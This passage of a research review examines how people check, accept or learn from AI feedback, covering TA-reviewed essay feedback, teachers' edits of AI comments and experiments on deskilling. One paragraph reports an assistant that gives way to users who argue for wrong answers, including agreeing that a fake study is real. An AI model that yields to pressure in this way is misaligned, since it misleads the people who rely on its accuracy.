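Participants in these experiments knew that researchers were studying them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines what people do outside experiments. It analyzes 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, drawn from two public collections of conversations with several chatbots. A language model classified each reply to a checkable answer. In 28.7% of these replies, people either checked the answer, by asking for evidence or confirmation, or challenged it, by disputing it or offering a correction.

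The answers often included little to inspect. About 32% seemed to invoke research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The detection method was imprecise, and the true share invoking authority may be closer to 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address.

Some features of an answer made a check or challenge more likely. The table shows how many times as high the chance of each was, relative to accepting the answer, when the feature was present:

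| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expressed uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggested verifying the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Included a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refused a request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

These are correlations, and the figures for web addresses come from a simpler analysis because so few answers included one. Links may prompt people to ask questions, or chatbots may supply links mostly on subjects where people are already doubtful. Kim and colleagues controlled which answers had sources in their experiment, and found that sources made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is a reason to doubt that the links themselves caused the extra questioning.

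The user's task and the position in the conversation predicted the next reply better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted it well. Biswas and Lin also found that people questioned at least 70% of the answers in 14.0% of longer conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Problems are usually harder to notice in a smooth paragraph than in code that fails to run. However, a writer can fix or delete a bad sentence without telling the chatbot, and the researchers would have counted that as acceptance. They also could not see searches or clicks on links.

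Questioning the assistant is also a weak way to check it. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, participants repeated their tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT how confident it was. They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in only 8. Disputing an answer can also lead the assistant to a wrong one. When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the ordinary assistant tested by Naveed and Fain ended up answering only 59.6% of questions correctly, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version. A student who doubts a citation therefore needs to look the study up, because the assistant may say that a fake study is real or agree that a real one is fake.

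## Teaching assistants who review AI feedback first

Students often can't check AI feedback because they are still learning the subject. Someone who already knows the subject can review the feedback before students see it. The risk then is that the reviewer, rather than the student, will accept the feedback passively.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested this arrangement in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants (TAs). Their tool, FeedbackWriter, suggests comments on student essays, and the TAs decide what to send. All the TAs had earned an A or A+ in the course and had a semester of training in giving feedback.

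### How FeedbackWriter drafts a comment

The essays tested students' understanding of economics more than their prose. One assignment asked them to analyze either a minimum price for almond milk or a tax on agricultural water. The instructors had split the rubric into about 35 items per essay, such as explaining that both consumers and producers bear the burden of the tax. For each item, GPT-4o works in three steps:

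1. It finds the sentences that address the item, and the tool highlights them.
2. It judges whether the essay satisfies the item, writing out its reasons before its verdict.
3. It drafts a comment. If the essay satisfies the item, the comment is praise. Otherwise, it is a hint or question that doesn't reveal the answer.

When one student discussed only how the tax affected consumers, the suggested comment began, "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" The TA sees each AI comment beside one that instructors supplied from earlier semesters. The TA can insert either comment, edit it, write a new one or send nothing. The TA can also reverse the AI's judgment, which switches the AI comment between praise and a hint.

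The AI's judgment is already filled in and stands unless the TA changes it. Lu and colleagues left the comment box empty to discourage overreliance, so the student receives only comments the TA adds.

### Better revisions, according to an AI grader

Each student wrote two essays and revised both after receiving feedback. The researchers randomly chose which TAs would use FeedbackWriter for the first essay, and the TAs switched for the second. When working without AI, TAs had a similar editor and a spreadsheet with the same rubric and earlier comments.

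| Average | Without AI | With FeedbackWriter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft score | 50% | 47% |
| Final draft score | 67% | 69% |
| Gain from revision | 17 points | 23 points |
| Later quiz score | 56% | 59% |

After adjusting for first-draft scores and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate that FeedbackWriter raised final scores by 5 percentage points, or about two rubric items. They report an effect size of d = 0.50 and compare it to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. That seems too generous, because final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. A 5-point gain is about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. The reported effect size may be larger because it was calculated using only the variation left after the adjustments.

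The researchers also randomized the 11 TAs with their whole sections, not individual students. Chance differences between sections could therefore affect the results more than one would expect from the number of students, although having every TA work under both conditions reduces this problem.

GPT-4o graded the drafts, using the same procedure that FeedbackWriter uses to judge rubric items. Lu and colleagues did not use the TAs' scores because they varied too much between TAs, and the first-draft scores were only provisional. To check the AI grader, a human expert made 2,100 judgments on 60 essays, and GPT-4o's judgments matched 84.6% of them.

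The same AI model suggested what to fix and graded the result using the same rubric, which could bias the scores. The researchers consider this unlikely because students wrote the essays themselves and the AI's hints did not contain the answers. But if the model regularly rejects a correct explanation of the tax burden because of its wording, students whose TAs used FeedbackWriter would be more likely to receive a comment about it. Rewording the explanation would then raise their scores without improving their essays. The expert's check can't rule this out because it doesn't show whether the grader's errors favored one condition. Human graders who didn't know which feedback each student had received could check for this bias.

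On the later quiz, students did not do significantly better after AI-assisted feedback. Xu Wang, one of the researchers, says in the university's article about the trial that such tools "can help students learn more effectively" (France, 2026, *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential*). The trial supports a claim about better revisions, but not this claim about learning.

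### How the TAs used the suggestions

FeedbackWriter logged the TAs' work on 703 first and final drafts. Of the 6,121 comments the TAs sent, 51.3% came from AI suggestions and 22% from instructors' earlier comments. The TAs edited 806 of these ready-made comments, or about 18%, after inserting them. They also reversed an average of 2.83 AI judgments per essay. The paper separately reports 2,747 corrected judgments, or 3.9 per essay, and does not explain the difference.

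Some of this was clearly critical engagement. One student called two products "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's general question might not have shown the student what was missing, so a TA added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" When students missed an entire concept, some TAs replaced several detailed comments with one about the underlying problem. To make changes like these, TAs had to compare the AI's suggestions with the essay.

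Unedited suggestions are harder to interpret. A TA might read an essay, notice that it leaves out producers, see that the AI's comment identifies the same problem, and insert the comment within two seconds. Accepting a correct suggestion quickly is not an error, and it saves time for harder cases. But a TA who inserted the comment without reading the essay would leave the same record.

Other teachers also leave most AI comments unchanged. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, analyzed 1,349 AI comments on students' short answers. The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of them without edits, and when they edited, they usually shortened the comment. The researchers caution that acceptance may reflect time pressure or the effort of editing rather than agreement. The teachers had also marked each answer as correct, partly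 correct or incorrect before the AI wrote anything, so they had already made the main judgment, which makes leaving the wording alone more reasonable.

With FeedbackWriter, the AI assesses the writing before the teaching assistant (TA) does. TAs said in interviews that they formed their own view before checking the AI's, but the logs don't show whether they did. The interviews may not be reliable, since one TA described giving feedback as "much quicker with the AI" even though average grading time was about the same with and without it.

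### Whether TAs caught the AI's mistakes

Lu and colleagues planted no errors in the suggestions, unlike the classroom trial in which students accepted many flawed ones, so the logs don't show how well TAs told right judgments from wrong ones. Some indirect evidence suggests that they missed mistakes. The expert disagreed with about 15% of the AI's judgments, while TAs reversed between 8% and 11%, depending on which published total is correct. The comparison is rough because the expert rated only a sample of essays and may have read the rubric differently. Even if the rates had matched, TAs might have reversed different judgments from the ones the expert disagreed with.

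The researchers may already have the data for a better test. About half of the expert's 60 essays probably came from the FeedbackWriter condition, which would provide roughly 1,000 judgments, including about 160 the expert considered wrong. The researchers could calculate a discrimination score, without planting any errors, by comparing how often TAs reversed the AI when it was wrong with how often they did so when it was right.

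Lu and colleagues cite the TAs' approval of 88.7% of the AI grader's judgments as further evidence that the grader is accurate. This approval rate is weak evidence because the TAs had seen the AI's judgments and could approve them by doing nothing.

Reversals also fell between assignments, from 4.7 per first draft to 0.7. The researchers credit a clearer rubric for the second assignment, which is plausible. But different TAs used FeedbackWriter for each assignment, and the second group may have checked less. Comparing the AI's error rate on the expert's 30 essays from each assignment would help distinguish these explanations.

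TAs noticed that when the AI made mistakes, it was usually too strict, and several preferred this. If the AI wrongly approved something, one explained, "I might skip over something." Lu and colleagues therefore suggest making such tools stricter, arguing that TAs can easily correct an overly harsh judgment.

An experiment with planted errors gives some reason for caution. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which they could change. A checklist showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the exercise deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and told others that an AI had.

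When the exercise deserved an 8, teachers' own marks were still off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the exercise deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference, but teachers' marks were off by more, about 1.8 to 1.9 points.

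The TAs may therefore be right that lenient mistakes are harder to correct, but teachers did not reliably fix harsh ones either, even with the correct answers marked for them. Goulas and colleagues tested a single mark per teacher, not comments on an essay. In FeedbackWriter, a harsh mistake that the TA misses could lead a student to rewrite an explanation that was already correct.

### Possible causes of the improvement

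Students whose TAs inserted more of the AI's hints produced better revisions, with each additional hint associated with a final score about half a percentage point higher. The hints may not have caused the higher scores, because TAs chose how many to insert. A TA who read an essay more closely may have inserted more hints and also written better comments of their own. Some essays may also have had gaps that were easier both to comment on and to fix. The researchers adjusted for the first draft's score, but that doesn't account for either possibility.

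They also tested five kinds of TA activity, and this was the only one with a significant result (p = 0.027). With five tests, one p-value this low could easily be due to chance. A stronger test would be to randomly hide some of the AI's hints from TAs and check whether students' revisions were worse.

Comparing work with and without FeedbackWriter gives better evidence that the tool helped, but it doesn't show which part of the tool mattered. Lu and colleagues credit the interface, the detailed rubric, and the combination of AI and TA expertise. But the same TAs used the same rubric in both conditions, so neither their expertise nor the rubric can explain the difference by itself.

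Both may still be necessary for the tool to work. Before the trial, the researchers and instructors rewrote vague rubric items for the AI. For example, "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" became a request to explain a particular economic loss and mention its size. AI judgments may be less useful where a course relies on unwritten conventions. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a case study of one course, found that AI grading often conflicted with TAs' judgment but that AI was useful for drafting feedback. The FeedbackWriter trial had no group that received AI comments directly, so it can't show how much the TAs' review added.

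The interface could have helped even without AI. FeedbackWriter showed a separate box for every rubric item, while TAs working without AI had to consult the spreadsheet. One TA said having all the items on screen made it harder to miss one. Giving TAs the same boxes without AI suggestions would show how much of the benefit came from the boxes alone.

Students also received much more feedback when their TAs used FeedbackWriter:

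| Feedback | Without AI | With FeedbackWriter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments per first draft, first assignment | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| Comments per first draft, second assignment | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Words per essay | 157 | 286 |
| Share of rubric items covered | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Clear and specific enough to act on | 76% | 89% |
| Guides students without giving the answer | 82% | 93% |
| Accurate about economics | 96.0% | 97.6% |

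GPT-4.1 produced the ratings in the last three rows, which closely matched human ratings of a sample. These ratings suggest that the comments improved in quality as well as number. TAs said they struggled to write hints that didn't reveal the answer, and some who had used FeedbackWriter first wanted to keep writing such hints without it but rarely had time. To separate quality from quantity, researchers could limit TAs to the same number of comments with and without AI.

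The accuracy ratings are mildly reassuring about overreliance, since TAs using AI suggestions did not send more false statements about economics. However, a comment can be accurate about economics and still ask for something the student has already explained.

### AI feedback followed by peer feedback

Students can also receive feedback directly from an AI and then from people. Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025), in *Writing With Machines and Peers*, studied this in an eight-week graduate class on educational technology, in which 10 of the 12 students took part. They wrote 3,500-word reviews, revised them after rubric-based feedback from an AI, and revised them again after comments from classmates.

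Most students engaged little with the AI. Seven sent it five messages or fewer, and some treated it mainly as a source of scores. One student, called Emma in the study, received top ratings on every criterion except communication, and she mostly corrected grammar. Students who sent more messages didn't always engage more deeply. Ethan sent 17 and questioned several suggestions, while Morgan sent 14, mostly asking for simpler explanations or for ways to raise the score.

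Students sometimes responded differently to similar advice from the AI and from classmates. Morgan did not act when the AI pointed out gaps in the paper's theory, but added theories after a classmate named them in a comment on the draft. Ethan told the AI that adding more theories would turn the paper into "a theory heaven". When a classmate suggested one of those theories, Ethan called it a "good idea" but still left it out.

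These cases show how a second reviewer can lead a writer to reconsider advice, but the class had no comparison group, so the cases can't show that combining AI and peer feedback improves writing. AI feedback always came first. Students may have responded differently to their classmates' comments because the draft was further along, the comments were more specific, or the students could discuss them in class. Zhu and colleagues call the approach a proof of concept. A trial could test it by varying the order of the two reviews and giving some students a second round of AI feedback instead of peer comments.

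## Whether saved effort reduces later writing skill

Many feedback designs add effort partly to help writers learn, on the assumption that people who do less of the work learn less. If that assumption is wrong, some of this effort, such as the extra workload with anchored comments, has no later benefit. Added effort can still help people catch errors at the time.

### Three experiments with cover letters

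In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28 and found that 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62% that it makes people learn less. The paper, revised in February 2026, also reports three preregistered experiments, for which the researchers recorded their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

Participants first edited a badly written cover letter and took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making important information easy to find. They then practised on another letter. The AI tool could rewrite that letter using the five principles, so it supplied the kind of finished text that friction designs delay or withhold. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, with a reward for doing well. GPT-4o scored each letter on the five principles. Other people,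 who didn't know how the writers had practised, compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview.

The table compares the unaided letters of people who had practised with the AI tool with those of each other group. The last column shows how often people chose each group's letters, with the AI group first. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences:

| Participants | Comparison group | Advantage of AI practice in score (d) | Chosen for interview |
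| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,238 | Practised alone | 0.38* | 54% vs 50%* |
| 2,238 | Did not practise | 0.47* | 54% vs 47%* |
| 2,997 | Had feedback from editors | 0.20* | 51% vs 51% |
| 2,997 | Used Google Search | 0.46* | 51% vs 47%* |
| 2,003 | Practised alone | 0.34* | 51% vs 47%* |
| 2,003 | Only saw an AI example | No clear difference | 51% vs 52% |

In the first experiment, people with the tool typed about a quarter as much as people who practised alone and reported less effort, though they finished only about 26 seconds sooner. Most participants took another test the next day, and the tool group's advantage had not shrunk. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two-thirds predicted that practising alone would teach more.

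In the second experiment, everyone rewrote a letter alone and improved it the next day with the AI tool, Google Search or feedback from a professional editor. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience and provided comments and a rewritten letter. On the unaided test, the AI group scored slightly higher than the group helped by editors, but people choosing whom to interview preferred neither group. The two groups reported similar effort, so this comparison reflects the quality of the help rather than the effort it saved.

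In the third experiment, some people didn't practise and only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten. They spent about three minutes less than people who practised alone, yet wrote better letters afterwards. They also did as well as people who had practised with the tool, both immediately and on a test the next day, which 633 participants took. Lira and colleagues conclude that people learned mainly from seeing a good example.

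### Practice that taught very little

In the first experiment, people who practised alone wrote no better the next day than people who hadn't practised (d = 0.05), so the effort the tool saved wasn't teaching people much. Those practising alone spent about four minutes on a letter without seeing a good version of it, and the single AI comment they received afterwards doesn't seem to have helped. Practising this way was probably what Bjork and Bjork call an undesirable difficulty. The experiments show that people can learn more with less work, but they don't show that people can skip useful practice without losing anything.

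The scoring may also have favored the tool, because the tool applied the same principles that GPT-4o used to score the letters. On a sample of 100 letters, GPT-4o's scores agreed with human ratings about as well as two human raters agreed with each other. But the interview choices, which did not depend on the principles, favored AI practice over practicing alone by only four percentage points.

Some participants may have learned a format more than a general skill. In the researchers' illustration, the tool turns a dense paragraph into a short list of labelled strengths. That format is easy to imitate in the next cover letter but less useful in an essay.

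The researchers planted no errors in the AI's rewrites, so participants had little reason to reject anything. Like iRULER's test of unaided revision, these experiments measured how well people wrote, not how well they judged suggestions.

### The MIT essay study

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from the MIT Media Lab. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 54 people in three groups of 18, who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no tools. Each group kept to its method for three sessions over four months while sensors recorded participants' brain activity. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, participants had 20 minutes per essay and used prompts from the SAT, an American college admission test. Only 18 people completed an optional fourth session, in which those who had used the language model wrote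 without it and those who had written unaided used the model.

The language model group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In the fourth session, people who had used the language model still showed reduced connectivity when they wrote without it. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible accumulated harm "cognitive debt".

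Most of these results do not measure writing skill. People who let an AI write some of their sentences would be expected to have trouble quoting them, and their low ownership ratings may be accurate. Weaker connectivity while an AI does part of the work does not show that someone will write worse later. The fourth session came closest to testing this, but it had very few participants, and they wrote on prompts they had seen before.

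Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that the original study needed about 159 people to detect a moderate effect reliably. They also point out that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they corrected for false positives. Some figures for particular essay topics rest on only two to four essays per group. The results and discussion sections contradict each other on which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session.

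The search engine group was as able to quote its essays as the group with no tools. Stanković and colleagues argue that this counts against the idea that more help from a tool means more cognitive debt. But people who use a search engine may still write their own sentences, which would explain why they remember them. The study doesn't establish that AI use weakens later writing, but it is a reason to test for this in a larger group.

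### Better essays without more knowledge

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), Fan, Tang and colleagues studied revision more directly. They had 117 university students spend two hours reading about education and writing an essay in English, their second language. The students then had an hour to revise with advice from ChatGPT, a chat with a writing expert, automated checklists or no extra help. The researchers did not let ChatGPT write the essay.

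Students with ChatGPT improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the topic or how well they applied that knowledge to a new one. The researchers use the term "metacognitive laziness" for leaving an AI to do the planning and checking that learners would otherwise do themselves. Their evidence is that students with ChatGPT moved repeatedly between asking it for help and revising, and returned to the reading materials less often than students without help.

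The term overstates the evidence. Students with ChatGPT consulted the instructions and rubric more often than students without help, and the two groups did about as much planning and monitoring. The experiment found no measurable loss of knowledge either, although with about 30 people per group it could have missed a modest difference. The results show that a better draft needn't mean more knowledge. But the students didn't write a later essay without help, so the experiment can't show whether they became better or worse writers.

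### Worse performance after brief help

Stronger evidence of harm comes from mathematics and reading. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The other two experiments were similar, with slightly different numbers of questions.

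| Average on the last three questions | Correct, after AI help | Correct, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fractions experiment | 57% | 74%* | 20% | 11%* |
| Second fractions experiment | 71% | 77%* | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89%* | 8% | 1%* |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but AI help let weak participants meet that threshold. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. The second experiment instead screened everyone on problems they attempted without AI, and the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

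After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those people got 65% of the final questions right, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had AI. The three groups had done about equally well on the first, unaided problems, but people with AI chose how to use it, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

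The skipped questions suggest that some participants lost motivation as well as practice. Losing a helpful assistant without warning may be annoying, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. People with something at stake might have kept trying. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately, so it is unclear whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

Students who practise with AI may do worse on a later exam without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, in which those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without it, but 17% worse on an unaided exam. Programmers may be affected similarly. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 mostly junior developers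 learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later knowledge test, although those who asked it for explanations learned more than those who had it do the work.

### Hints before answers

A small change to the assistant may prevent much of this harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave 704 British adults a similar set of fraction problems, but used an assistant that offered guidance first and gave a complete answer only on request. On the later unaided test, people who had used this assistant got 62% right, and those who had worked without AI got 65%. The difference was not significant, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a harm like the one in Liu's second experiment.

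The researchers also tried two ways of discouraging people from asking for answers. After each problem, one group received feedback on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Another group earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no help or only guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer. A third group received both the feedback and the points scheme.

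Overall, people who received the feedback asked for fewer complete answers and did somewhat better on the unaided test. The improvement was significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance, so it needs to be replicated. The points had no significant effect on either outcome. People who had only the points used the assistant less and reported more effort than people who had only the feedback, but they got 58% of the test right, compared with 67%.

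### Effort spent on something else

AI can also change what people spend their effort on. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 210 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it in up to 35 minutes. Those who could use ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test immediately afterwards and 0.27 higher about a week later. They spent as long on the task as the other students, but less of that time drafting and more of it reading and searching for information. They used AI mostly for explanations, and only 16% had it draft text.

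This finding is less certain because students who had been allowed to use AI while learning were also more likely to break the rules during the test, which could have raised their scores. It is still plausible, since students who spend less time on sentences have more time to learn about gene editing. But spending less time on sentences could do harm when the goal is to learn to write them.

A study at Iowa State University also suggests that writing with AI can require a different kind of work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds* (2026), Abram Anders and Emily Dux Speltz analyzed reflections by 38 undergraduates from 22 majors who took an experimental course on AI and writing in 2023 or 2024. In one exercise, students got an AI to produce a convincing falsehood, such as an invented source, to see how reliable fluent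 text can appear. A journalism student found that ChatGPT wrote poor opening sentences for news stories but was more useful when the student explained the rules for them and asked for feedback on one already written.

Anders and Dux Speltz conclude that using AI productively takes more thought, because writers have to plan, evaluate and decide what to delegate. This conclusion describes how students saw their work in a course that taught them to question AI. It doesn't show that other students think this much when they use ChatGPT on their own, and the researchers don't claim that the course made anyone a better writer.

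### Why the results differ

The experiments that tested people after removing the AI differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What the AI supplied | When the test came | Result compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lira and colleagues | Rewritten cover letters | Same day and next day | Better |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly explanations | Same day and a week later | Better |
| Maier and colleagues | Hints, with answers on request | Immediately | No clear difference |
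| Liu and colleagues | Complete answers on request | Immediately | Worse |

Whether saved effort reduces later skill probably depends most on the kind of task. A rewritten cover letter shows writing principles in practice, so a reader can imitate it, whereas the numerical answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to solve the next one. Lira and colleagues make this distinction and doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming.

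Revision includes both kinds of task. A writer who sees a wordy sentence cut in half can learn to cut the next one. But if the AI fixes a flawed inference in a student's proposal, the corrected sentence doesn't show the student how to notice such a flaw. By this reasoning, writers could learn style from rewrites but would learn more about argument from questions. No experiment has compared rewrites and questions on both kinds of problem and then tested how well writers revise without help.

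The result also depends on whether the comparison group learned anything. People solving fractions alone saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, but people rewriting cover letters alone never saw a good version of the letter. Whatever the task, AI help is likely to look better when the alternative is unproductive practice.

Some evidence supports attempting the work first. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people who began an essay alone developed more distinct arguments with enough time than under time pressure, while those who had AI from the start did not. However, the study measured the essays, not the writers' later skill. The cover-letter experiments also suggest that a first attempt isn't always necessary, since people learned from a rewritten letter they hadn't worked on. But they had already edited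 another letter and taken the lesson, so they knew what to look for.

Testing writers later could show less harm or less benefit from AI. A drop in motivation after losing an assistant might disappear overnight, while something learned from an example might fade within weeks. The cover-letter advantage lasted a day and the knowledge gain in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* lasted a week, but both followed a single session with AI. Neither result shows what happens to someone who accepts rewrites several times a week for a year. That writer may learn a lot from early rewrites but later stop reading them closely.

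### A count of 75 studies

In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist David Deming (2026) reviewed 75 studies of AI in education, most of them randomized trials, and judged 49 broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. In January 2026, when far fewer good studies existed, Deming had argued that AI without guidelines harmed learning. By November, the newer trials had made Deming more optimistic, though not about letting AI do the thinking and writing. Deming recommends that students think for themselves first and then use AI as a tutor or critic.

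This informal count, published as a blog post, gives small and large studies equal weight and does not combine their effect sizes. The studies also cover different uses of AI, including tutoring, feedback and writing. Even if a specially designed mathematics tutor improves learning, a student who accepts AI rewrites may not learn to write.

Deming also considered whether researchers had left unfavorable results unpublished. Of the 14 studies that Deming could confirm were preregistered, 9 (64%) were positive, almost the same share as among all 75 (65%). Deming takes this as a sign that publication bias is not a serious problem. This is weak evidence, because with only 14 studies the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 87%. Preregistration makes missing results easier to notice, but it doesn't ensure that researchers publish them, and Deming could count only studies whose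 results were public.
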